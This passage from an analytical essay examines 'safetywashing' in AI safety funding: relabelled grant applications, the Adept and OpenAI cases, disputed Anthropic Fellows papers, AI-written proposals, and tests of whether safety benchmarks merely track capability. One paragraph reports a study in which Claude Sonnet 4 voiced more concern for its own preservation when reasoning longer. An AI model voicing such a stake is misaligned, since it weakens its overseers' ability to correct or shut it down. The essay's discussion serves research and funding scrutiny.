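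The dispute depends on how quickly funders can see poor results. A funder can soon see whether a grantee has run a conference, but a project in alignment theory may produce nothing usable for years even when everyone involved is sincere. The need to win renewal therefore probably disciplines grantees less in that field than Kuhn's critics assumed.

Kuhn's own evidence was thin. Several acquaintances told Kuhn they had heard other people say that a few of the right words would get you free things, so the remark reached readers at least third-hand. CitizenTen reported similar talk, and both may have picked up the same rumours. Kuhn recalled hearing many more examples but could not reconstruct them.

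One piece of evidence is stronger. Kuhn spoke to a grantee with substantial funding from at least one very large donor. The grantee admitted that the case for the work, judged by the donor's own priorities, was "tenuous at best". This is close to admitting that the description of the work was stretched, and the grantee would certainly know. Kuhn didn't name the grantee, the donor or the cause, so the work may have had nothing to do with AI safety. Kuhn also thought that the work would do a great deal of good if it succeeded, and did not consider the money wasted.

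*The funding conversation we left unfinished*, written when Anthropic's staff were expecting to become rich, raises these worries again. Its author thinks FTX's collapse ended the discussion when it had barely started, and fears that new money will make the old problems worse. The essay gives a reason to expect relabelling but no new example of it, since it relies on the 2022 posts and a 2024 complaint about showy spending.

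### Adept's "safest path to general intelligence"

When Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in 2022, Scholl's example was a new company that wanted to train AI to use every API in the world (an API is the interface through which one program operates another). Scholl did not name the company, but the phrase Scholl quoted, "safest path to general intelligence", matches the launch announcement of Adept, a San Francisco start-up founded by former Google and OpenAI researchers. The New Savanna blog post *I called it. Adept intends to make it so* (2022) preserves the passage.

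Adept planned a digital assistant that would operate ordinary office software for its users, and called this the safest route. It said its models would be much narrower in scope than giant models that generate language or make decisions on their own, and that bias would be easier to reduce because the models would be an interface to existing tools. It also said the product would let the company learn people's preferences and build in human feedback at every step.

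A sincere person could hold these arguments, but the claim to narrow scope fits poorly with Adept's ambitions. In *ACT-1* (2022), a September post about its first large model, Adept defined general intelligence as a system that can do anything a human can do in front of a computer, and presented its model as the first step towards one. A system that can send emails and change records can do more damage than one that only writes text. Adept acknowledged in the same post that such systems could cause harm if misused or misaligned with what users want. Its remedies were human feedback, staged release and machine learning techniques against misuse.

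Scholl guessed that the project would make it harder to keep advanced AI safe, but had not spoken to anyone at the company and knew its plans only from its website. The case could therefore be a stretched description or an honest disagreement. Adept used "aligned" much as the chatbot company does, to mean that a product satisfies its users.

Adept announced $65m from investors at its launch, in a round led by the venture capital firms Greylock and Addition. Its launch post used the word "safest", but the press release for the same launch called the product "a practical path to general intelligence", and the September post also used "practical" alone. The Greylock partner who joined Adept's board did not use "safest" either when explaining the investment, and praised the team for "pushing the frontier of generally capable models" and for the business value it would create. Investors or recruits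 may still have liked the safety claim, but nothing in these documents shows that it persuaded any of them.

No grant appears in the record either. Adept's *Announcing our Series B* (2023) reported another $350m, in a round led by General Catalyst. The rounds total $415m, close to the $414m that Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* reported investors had put in. Amazon later hired much of the staff, leaving the company with about a third of its employees, and the investors roughly got their money back. If Adept's claim was safetywashing, it was aimed at the public, and these sources don't show that any safety funder lost money.

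A commenter on Scholl's proposal found it hard to imagine a smart person believing the argument, but thought the label could still help a company affiliate itself with AI safety, because few people have time to criticise every second-tier AI company. A grantmaker can insist on an answer before paying.

### The Anthropic Fellows papers

Anthropic runs a paid fellowship called the "Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research". In August 2025 a commenter on a public forum argued that two papers from its latest round were not about AI safety. Both papers are public, so anyone can check this claim.

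*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which AI models do worse the longer they reason. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with minimal reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90 per cent when it reasoned at length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent.

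Four of the five failures the researchers list concern ordinary accuracy. The fifth came from a separate set of safety tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer. The commenter acknowledged the safety result but objected that most of the paper was about something else. Gema and colleagues justified the whole paper on safety grounds, arguing that such failures show what current training methods may be encouraging by accident. A defender added that research on inverse scaling, where more resources make a model worse at a task, had been a safety project for years.

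The other paper is a harder case. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tackled the problem of training a model on questions that people cannot answer reliably. Their method has the model label its own training examples, and searches for the set of labels that hangs together best. It scores a set of labels D as

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct. α sets the balance between them in the overall score. The search starts from a few random labels, commonly eight. It then picks an example, has the model choose the most likely label, repairs any contradictions and keeps the new set if the score has risen. Early on, it sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck.

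Models trained this way matched models trained on correct labels on tests of truthfulness and mathematics. They identified whether a man or a woman had written a blog post with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for human judges. Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it scored as well as a version trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

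The paper by Wen and colleagues can count as scalable oversight, which means finding ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. One commenter thought it was instead one of the most capability-improving things a researcher could study. According to its abstract, the method can improve the training of frontier models. The commenter also argued that the tests with safety-sounding names measured something else, because TruthfulQA checks whether a model falls for common misconceptions, and Alpaca, the test of helpfulness and harmlessness, consists almost entirely of innocuous requests. Wen and colleagues partly agree, since they call all three of their main benchmarks popular measures of capability.

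The deeper objection was that many different sets of goals are internally consistent, so a method that rewards consistency may not pass on the goals people want. In one of the paper's own experiments, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to the sun. The method brings out concepts a model already holds and cannot teach it an unusual human preference.

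A defender listed eight claims that would all have to be true for the method to help with oversight. The two weakest were that helpful, honest and harmless behaviour is the most natural way for a model to extend what it learned on easy tasks, and that the method finds this natural extension. The defender thought the argument fairly plausible overall, but the critic thought it would justify almost any technique that uses AI to help train better AI. They disagreed about how a model generalises, and an experiment could in principle settle much of that.

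The one-in-six figure came from a defender of the programme. They said it would be acceptable if about a sixth of projects ended up not primarily about safety and another sixth served both safety and capabilities, since research often changes direction and investment in capabilities is about 30 times larger than in safety. The original critic adopted the figure and replied that applicants to a safety programme should know about it in advance. The defender later estimated that about 5.25 projects in six were aimed at safety. These are impressions of one early cohort. Anthropic now reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65 per cent of whom have published work from their fellowship.

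The programme also doesn't closely fit the pattern of relabelling projects to win grants. According to Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with them. A fellow on a disputed paper was therefore probably working on a subject the company had offered, and hadn't persuaded a funder to support it. If the safety label misled anyone, it misled potential applicants and the public. Both papers describe their methods and results openly. The elicitation paper is best described as dual-use research, and the dispute about both papers looks like honest disagreement.

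### Does safetywashing require intent?

The same discussion became an argument about what "safetywashing" means. The critic had called the labelling a central example of it, then clarified that the researchers had not done it on purpose. The defender replied that "accidental safetywashing" made about as much sense as "accidental first-degree murder". The defender argued that the word describes companies that advertise safety for good publicity, and that a sincere researcher with a poor argument has just done bad safety research.

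Another participant thought this was plainly wrong, arguing that most greenwashing isn't a conscious scheme because people talk themselves into believing whatever their employer needs. The participant said that AI companies stand to gain billions of dollars by confusing safety with capabilities, and that outsiders would naturally be suspicious of a "cigarette safety" researcher at a tobacco company. On this view, research should be judged by whether commercial incentives explain it better than a neutral concern about risk does.

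A researcher who knew some of the paper's contributors objected that the word works as a personal attack. The objector said these people had cared about AI risk before joining the company, and that "their motives have warped their judgement" needs more evidence than the simpler explanation, "they are mistaken". The objector also argued that if the company's researchers were knowingly faking safety work, some true believers would have resigned and said so. The reply was that former staff had signed agreements restricting what they could say, and that people around FTX had also kept quiet about recklessness they knew of. The critic of Anthropic also doubted that most fellows had spent long in the safety community before they arrived.

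Both sides were partly right, because they were asking different questions. If safetywashing means misleading presentation, a sincere person can do it, just as a sincere shop assistant can repeat a manufacturer's false claim, though intent still matters for blame. The point about simplicity is also sound, but it doesn't help much when the incentive is large and the errors all favour the employer. Each such error is weak evidence of bias, so a long run of them would be strong evidence.

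A grantmaker can often avoid the question of motive, because concluding that the work won't help is enough to refuse an application. Refusing ever to deal with the applicant again, or warning other funders about dishonesty, requires evidence of what the applicant knew. Using one word for both judgements encourages people to allege dishonesty when they have only shown that a project is weak, and encourages the accused to defend their characters instead of their projects.

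### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI is the most prominent recipient of safety money to have later become a large commercial business. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced $30m over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. The grant supported the organisation as a whole and was not tied to a particular safety project.

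Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, knew that most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing the state of the art in AI research, and said so in a published summary. It still filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI because Karnofsky and another board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and a say in OpenAI's approach, rather than from the research the grant funded.

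An organisation that relabels its work wants the funder to overlook what the work is, but Open Philanthropy published a description of OpenAI's work. Open Philanthropy was also unusually close to OpenAI. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Those ties make it unlikely that OpenAI misled Open Philanthropy about its work, but they also make the funder's favourable judgement less independent. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before it was published.

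The fullest criticism of the grant at the time, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, namely endorsement as an AI safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

An anonymous account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* supports part of the premise. It describes Sam Altman as happy for Open Philanthropy to join in and unbothered if it declined, with no sign that OpenAI was selling a board seat because it needed the money. The commenter also rejected the idea that the grant created OpenAI. The commenter said Karnofsky's role was to make room for safety and governance concerns and encourage the other leaders to spend time on them, but thought it hard to tell what difference any one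 board member makes.

If Hoffman was right, the funder gave the recipient the safety label, whereas in a relabelled application the applicant supplies it. That could still mislead later donors, recruits and officials who took the grant as certification of the recipient's safety work. A funder can avoid some of this by publishing exactly why it made the grant, as Open Philanthropy largely did, but people tend to remember who received a grant and forget why.

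The OpenAI grant's share of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding has since fallen to about 5 per cent. By November 2025 the funder had given more than $580m to AI safety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). OpenAI created a for-profit structure in 2019, while the grant was still running, and its commercial arm has grown enormously since. People who think this betrayed the nonprofit's purpose can reasonably call it mission drift, but it is not evidence that anyone misdescribed OpenAI in 2017, when the funder had written that most of the laboratory's work was capabilities research.

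### How many cases meet the strict standard?

| Case | Can outsiders identify the project? | Is there a record of what the funder heard? | Did the work fail to match? | Did the applicant know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New" line of research | No | Only Linch's summary | One scientist's opinion suggests so | Linch thought it a matter of character |
| Buzzword application | No | Only Linch's summary | Grantmakers could not see a difference | Unknown |
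| Kuhn's acquaintance | No | No | By the person's own admission, largely | Possibly, but perhaps only later |
| Adept | Yes | Announcements mention no grant | Disputed | No evidence |
| Two Fellows papers | Yes | Mentors offered the projects | Disputed | No evidence |
| OpenAI | Yes | The funder's own summary | No | Does not arise |

The pattern in the table partly reflects what funders and applicants choose to publish. Funders have good reasons to keep rejected applications private, so outsiders can't examine the cases with the best evidence of a mismatch. Applicants who won money for relabelled projects have reason to keep quiet. We should therefore expect few proven cases even if relabelling were common.

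None of the six cases meets the strict standard for relabelling, so none meets the higher standard for pretence. A looser standard would accept a first-hand account from a grantmaker who consulted a specialist. By that standard, the "new" line of research probably qualifies as misrepresentation, and as relabelling if the academic would have done the same work anyway. The buzzword application might qualify if its file were public.

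## Why do grantmakers miss it?

The Long-Term Future Fund learned that the "new" line of research was routine only because Linch kept asking until a scientist in a neighbouring field recognised it. Grantmakers miss relabelling when nobody has the time, the knowledge or a reason to ask, and they seldom find out later that they should have asked.

There may also be less opportunistic relabelling than the 2022 warnings suggest. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) wrote of his two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team that "there are grifters out there", but that they troubled him far less than he had expected because nearly everyone he dealt with was relatively honest. He could count only the grifters he noticed. His employer also finds most of its grantees itself, so he probably met a more trustworthy group than a fund with open applications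 would. Still, his account is first-hand evidence, which the 2022 posts mostly lacked.

### Funders rarely learn which grants were mistakes

A funder of malaria control can watch malaria rates and gradually learn which kinds of grant work. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that funders of AI governance can't learn this way, because an AI catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and in the meantime nobody can tell which paper made it less likely. Funders can count publications and citations, but Green-Lowe thought these were poor measures of how far a paper had reduced the risk.

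Green-Lowe complained that funders favour research over advocacy. He did not discuss relabelling, but his argument applies especially strongly to it. A funder can notice when a grantee produces nothing, but the chatbot company would deliver every test it had promised, on time and with charts. At the six-monthly check-in, it would truthfully tell the investigator that the project was going well.

Green-Lowe also thought that grantmakers had nobody to learn from. He checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of AI safety staff at five funders: the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, and two that mostly advise or act for wealthy donors, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. He found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. One person had spent a decade as a mainstream charity's chief development officer,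 a job that mostly involves raising money, and a few others had worked for ordinary nonprofits. Green-Lowe mentions that Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years, but that person was not on its AI team.

He concluded that funders applied no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. He based this mainly on the replies his own group had received. Open Philanthropy expressed doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" and lobbying record, without giving any scores or benchmarks. Longview said only that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Two other applicants described similar experiences.

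Careful funders may also send short refusal letters, so a short letter is weak evidence about the investigation behind it. Green-Lowe also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy published six considerations, which it weighed "holistically", and that managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that these funders did not publish criteria precise enough for an applicant to predict the score.

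He had a large stake in the dispute, since all five funders had turned his group down and it had stopped operating for lack of money. He had also spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services under the kind of scored system he recommends. That experience is relevant, but the comparison makes his case look stronger than it is. An inspector can see whether a shelter has clean beds, but counting AI safety papers won't reliably identify relabelled projects, because they can produce such papers too.

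Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft a week before he published it. Several corrected facts, though he thought none of the corrections affected his main point. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund anywhere had formalised criteria, which is wrong, since several foundations publish theirs. Another manager had once suggested comparing projects in "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe. By 2025 this manager thought such estimates were too hard to get right and grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guess.

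Coefficient Giving is more confident that it has learned something. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that since 2015 its staff had made hundreds of AI grants and watched what those grants did or didn't achieve. They also see private information about grantees, but outsiders can't check it, and the post was a job advertisement.

Hazell gives a public example of a success that is hard to overlook. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. A relabelled project that ends in an adequate evaluation paper gives nobody a reason to look at the grant again, so funders probably remember more of their successes than of these mistakes.

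### What one funder's refusal does to the next

Suppose 100 projects apply to a well-informed fund, and 20 of them are relabelled. The fund rejects 15 of those 20, along with 20 of the 80 sincere projects. Of the 65 it pays for, 5 (about 8 per cent) are relabelled.

The 35 refused projects then apply to a newer donor who doesn't know about the refusals. Fifteen of them, or 43 per cent, are relabelled. If this donor catches a third of those and funds everything else, it funds 10 relabelled projects and 20 sincere ones, so a third of its grants are misdirected. Its only mistake was to assume that its applicants were a typical mix. This is adverse selection, and it does the most harm to the donors who are least able to detect it.

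The size of the effect depends on why the first fund refuses projects. If it is so short of money that it also turns away 60 of the 80 sincere projects, the newer donor sees 15 relabelled projects among 75, which is 20 per cent, the same as the original proportion. A commenter on Linch's list made the general point that the next funder should worry about refusals caused by bad applicants but not those caused by an empty budget. The newer donor usually can't tell why a project was refused, or whether any other funder has looked at it at all.

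Some donors have relied on another funder's judgement without finding out what it was. A colleague of Linch talked to several who had paid for projects because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would approve them and thought they could pay faster than the fund. The colleague found that the fund had already refused some of these projects, and doubted that several others would have met its standard.

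A co-founder of a platform for funding AI safety projects had heard funders reason that something was probably wrong with any project that fell within the Long-Term Future Fund's remit but had no money from it. Funders who reason this way would also wrongly reject a sincere project that the fund had refused only because it couldn't find an expert to assess it.

An opportunistic applicant can also just keep applying. If each of five funders has a 10 per cent chance of being taken in, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one pays is

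1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

Funders who consult the same people tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance that at least one of them is wrong would lie somewhere between 10 and 41 per cent. The applicant needs only one funder to be wrong, even if all the others turn the project down.

Publishing refusals would help, but funders have decent reasons not to, beyond protecting applicants' private information. Linch points out that grantmakers don't have time to write up their reasons, and that a fund looks like a bully if it publicly criticises an applicant it rejected. Other funders might also copy a highly subjective judgement until it became the applicant's reputation. A colleague at the fund says data protection makes it difficult to share most applications even privately. Often the other funder never asks, and applicants don't volunteer that they were turned down.

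### Endorsements in place of checking

A grantmaker who can't judge a proposal often asks someone who knows the applicant. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund explained a decision on Green-Lowe's group by saying, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." Hazell says grantmakers have to defer a lot because their remits are so broad.

Relying on endorsements is often sensible. A former colleague knows whether the applicant finishes projects, shares credit and tells the truth, which a proposal can't show. But the colleague may know no more than the grantmaker about whether a particular set of tests is relevant to deceptive AI. The endorsements that came with the buzzword application didn't settle that question for Linch's fund. Endorsements are much better evidence of whether an applicant is pretending than of whether they have overstated the project's relevance, because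 honest people often overstate it.

Several endorsements may also rest on a single check, or on none. For example, one donor might fund the chatbot company after a pleasant conversation, another might follow because the first did, and a researcher might then recommend the company as well supported. The next funder hears three favourable opinions, though nobody has read the tests. A commenter on Linch's list suggested that people should defer more in fields where most others do their own checking, and less where most others defer. Another compared this to Grossman and Stiglitz's result in economics that if market prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody could profit from finding it out, so people would stop looking. A trusted list of grantees has the same weakness, because the more funders rely on it, the less any of them has to gain from checking it.

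Green-Lowe suspected that friendships between grantmakers and researchers biased decisions in the researchers' favour, though he gave no example of a grant this affected. The two groups do come from the same circle. After a 2026 hiring round for grantmakers that drew over 1,500 applications, Coefficient Giving told unsuccessful candidates that those who stood out already had meaningful exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field. That is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know the field can't judge proposals in it.

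A small community also deters lying. One commenter thought that hiding an earlier rejection from a funder would never be worth it in a community this close. That is probably right for people who expect to stay in it, but less so for a company with other income.

The easiest way to seem like part of the AI safety community is to learn its vocabulary. Someone who has read the right forums for a month sounds like a colleague, while a sincere engineer who calls the problem "reliability" and knows nobody in the field may look irrelevant. If grantmakers treat familiar language as a sign of commitment, they will fund some opportunists and reject some sincere applicants.

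### Too little time for unfamiliar subjects

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he said he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If they direct a little over $1bn this year, as he expected, each is responsible for an average of roughly $17m to $33m. Many are generalists who may assess a treaty verification project one week and an information security project the next.

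Grantmakers probably miss relabelling more for lack of time than lack of expertise. A generalist with a few spare days who knows whom to call can find out what is normal in a subfield, as Linch did, but a specialist with forty applications to read that week may not. Most managers at the Long-Term Future Fund reviewed applications while holding demanding full-time jobs. Someone on the fund's side replied to Green-Lowe that very few qualified people want to make grants full-time. Part-time recruits take nearly as much effort to assess as full-time ones, and they leave sooner.

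The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. A commenter who has sometimes been one of them asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same instead of complaining about a shortage of staff. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient Giving gladly funds many of the same groups. But he knew specific information about some grantees that made him pessimistic about them, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would still have funded them.

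If he is right, one funder had information that would have changed another's grants, and one reply suggested that he share it. But he named no grantee, and he was recruiting staff for the slower method, which gave him a reason to think well of it.

Another commenter doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers, roughly estimating that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 make grants. That is 28 workers, or perhaps three organisations, per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was the wrong ratio, because much of the job is bringing new people into the field.

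Coefficient Giving has been moving staff towards designing organisations and finding founders for them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications. This shift is one reason it closed its AI governance call. An organisation that the funder designed itself is unlikely to be a relabelled product, so the shift should protect Coefficient Giving from opportunistic applicants. But it may also send unsolicited applicants, sincere or not, to smaller and faster funders, who have less time to examine them.

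One commenter thought AI safety grantmakers were investigating less rigorously than they had a year earlier, but stressed that this was subjective. Newly rich employees of AI companies will start with no records of past applicants, and those who want advice will compete for the attention of the same few dozen people.

### Fluent applications now cost almost nothing

A newcomer can now use a language model to imitate an alignment researcher's writing in minutes, which until recently required reading a fair amount of alignment research. At a webinar covered in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Geraint Rees of University College London said that AI agents can draw on a researcher's publications, the funder's criteria and earlier winning applications, then write and submit a proposal themselves, so that one more application takes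 no extra work. Manifund publishes applications, so such an agent would have plenty of AI safety proposals to imitate.

Easier rewriting matters little to the chatbot company and has a larger effect on the people who read applications. Twelve research funders in six countries received 57 per cent more applications in 2025 than in 2022, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. The increase ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The institute thinks AI played a significant part but that some of the changes may have other explanations. A funder with 57 per cent more applications and the same staff has about a third less time for each.

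The best evidence on the proposals themselves comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. They obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, that two large American universities had sent to the NSF and NIH between 2021 and 2025. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, when few people used such tools, and compared its word choices with those in the originals. This let them estimate the share of sentences in any later abstract that a model had written or altered. The estimates rose sharply from 2023 and fell into two clusters, one near zero and another at around 10 to 15 per cent.

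They also measured how closely each abstract resembled work the same agency had funded the year before. The more AI writing a scientist used, the closer the resemblance. Among funded projects, those with high AI use scored about five percentile points lower on distinctiveness than those with low use at the NSF, and about four points lower at the NIH. High use was also associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but there was no detectable difference at the NSF.

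These comparisons are between proposals by the same scientist, so they don't simply reflect better scientists using better tools, but they are still correlations. Scientists may use AI more often for safe, incremental proposals, which the NIH might have funded anyway. The Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) presents the link as causal, a claim Qian and colleagues expressly decline to make.

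Scientists who used more AI had not moved any further from their own earlier proposals, yet their new proposals were closer to what the agency had just funded. Relabelling would produce that pattern, and so would an honest decision to propose the most fundable part of one's existing work. AI rewrites of the 2021 abstracts were no closer to funded work than the originals, so Qian and colleagues argue that the ideas themselves converged. But those were ordinary rewrites, and the test doesn't cover an opportunistic applicant who asks the model to fit the project to the funder's priorities.

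Reviewers seem to be finding it harder to tell proposals apart. Bulla and Mikula (2026) report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that about 20 per cent of proposals in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie competition used to score below the 70 per cent quality threshold, but only about 5 per cent did in the latest round. They blame AI-assisted writing for separating a proposal's form from its scientific substance. The timing fits, but more generous reviewers or stronger applicants could also explain the drop.

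General science funders have responded to AI-generated applications mostly with rules about authorship and volume. In July 2025 the NIH capped how many applications a researcher can submit each year, 404 Media reported, saying that some researchers were submitting large numbers, some of which AI tools may have generated. It also said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. The NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI. NLnet (2025), a Dutch foundation that supports open internet technology, requires applicants to say where they used generative AI and to keep a log of their prompts. Denmark's science minister told Science|Business that the country's public foundations were being "run over with possibly AI-generated applications".

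None of these rules would stop the chatbot company, which could write its misleading application itself, or have a model polish it and disclose that. Rees also thinks bans are unenforceable, because AI-writing detectors wrongly flag many human authors.

AI tools do lasting damage by making fluent safety language weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose four in five applicants are sincere, and that 80 per cent of sincere applicants can write convincing safety prose but only 20 per cent of opportunistic ones can. A convincing application then comes from a sincere applicant 94 per cent of the time. If AI tools raise those shares to 95 per cent of sincere applicants and 85 per cent of opportunistic ones, the figure falls to 82 per cent, barely above the 80 per cent the reviewer could have assumed without reading the application.

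Some sincere people gain from the change, including researchers who write poorly in English and newcomers who never learned the jargon. Rees wants funders to put more weight on an applicant's record, which AI can't easily simulate, but that could undo the gain. The Research on Research Institute warns that new assessment methods may concentrate money on people who have already succeeded, and much of the new money in AI safety is meant to attract people with no record in the field.

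## How can a funder test whether the work is safety work?

Anyone can now write fluently about AI safety, so a funder learns more from the work an applicant proposes than from how the application is worded. Tests of that work range from a short calculation to a phone call to a specialist. Each test misses some kinds of relabelling, and applicants can prepare for a test if they know the funder uses it.

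### Does the benchmark just measure capability?

Many safety proposals offer a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether existing safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. If a bigger model earns a higher "safety" score just because it is more capable overall, its developer can present ordinary progress as safety progress. Ren and colleagues thought researchers had a similar incentive to present capabilities work to grantmakers as safety work.

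Their test has four steps.

1. Score a set of models on ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. Put the benchmarks on one scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Find the weighted average of the benchmarks along which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score. This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models.
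4. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by the safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the two orders. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for opposite ones.

A small funder can probably simplify the third step by using a plain average. In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the study, one of the researchers suspected that this would give very similar results.

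Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at a similar level is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capabilities score |
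|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
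| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. That makes the problem more urgent, since it will probably grow as models improve.

Verbal arguments predicted these results badly. Much the same argument applies to two kinds of test of whether a model withstands hostile inputs, yet ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool older models, had a correlation of 0.82, while the jailbreak tests all had negative correlations. Even the choice of formula can matter. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20.

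The TruthfulQA figure gives some support to the commenter's claim that the Anthropic Fellows paper on elicitation used tests with safety-sounding names that measured something else. However, that paper compared different ways of training the same model. A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still show a real safety gain when the model stays fixed, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge for the Brier score.

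Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a safety benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation isn't evidence of bad faith either. Dan Hendrycks, who took part in the study, had helped to create ETHICS, one of the benchmarks it found to be highly correlated with capabilities.

### A worked example with five models

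Suppose the chatbot company asks for money to publish its customer-service tests as an "alignment benchmark". Another applicant proposes a benchmark of how often a model admits a mistake when hiding it would earn a better rating. The funder asks each applicant for a pilot version and runs both on five models. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Capabilities score (rank) | Chatbot tests passed (rank) | Mistakes admitted (rank) |
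|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 (1) | 88% (1) | 66% (3) |
| B | 2.0 (2) | 74% (2) | 55% (4) |
| C | 0.5 (3) | 58% (4) | 83% (1) |
| D | −1.5 (4) | 61% (3) | 48% (5) |
| E | −4.0 (5) | 52% (5) | 71% (2) |

For each model, the funder takes the difference d between its capability rank and its benchmark rank, squares it and adds up the squares. With n models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

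The chatbot tests put only C and D in a different order, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For the other benchmark they add up to 22, and the correlation is −0.1. The chatbot tests mostly rank models by general ability, while the other benchmark doesn't. The funder still has to find out whether the other benchmark measures honesty.

Five models are too few for a real decision. Two unrelated rankings of five models will have a correlation of 0.4 or more by chance about 26 per cent of the time. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. With seven models the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 it was 0.02.

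An applicant who chooses the models can pick ones that produce the correlation they want, as a commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warned. If the chatbot company replaced model E with an equally weak model that it had trained on its own refund policy, and that model passed 90 per cent of the tests, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to −0.1. The funder can prevent this by fixing the list of models in advance.

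Such a test is now fairly easy to run. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, published the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They suggest that the developer of a new benchmark run it on some of those models and compare the results with the published scores.

### What later studies changed

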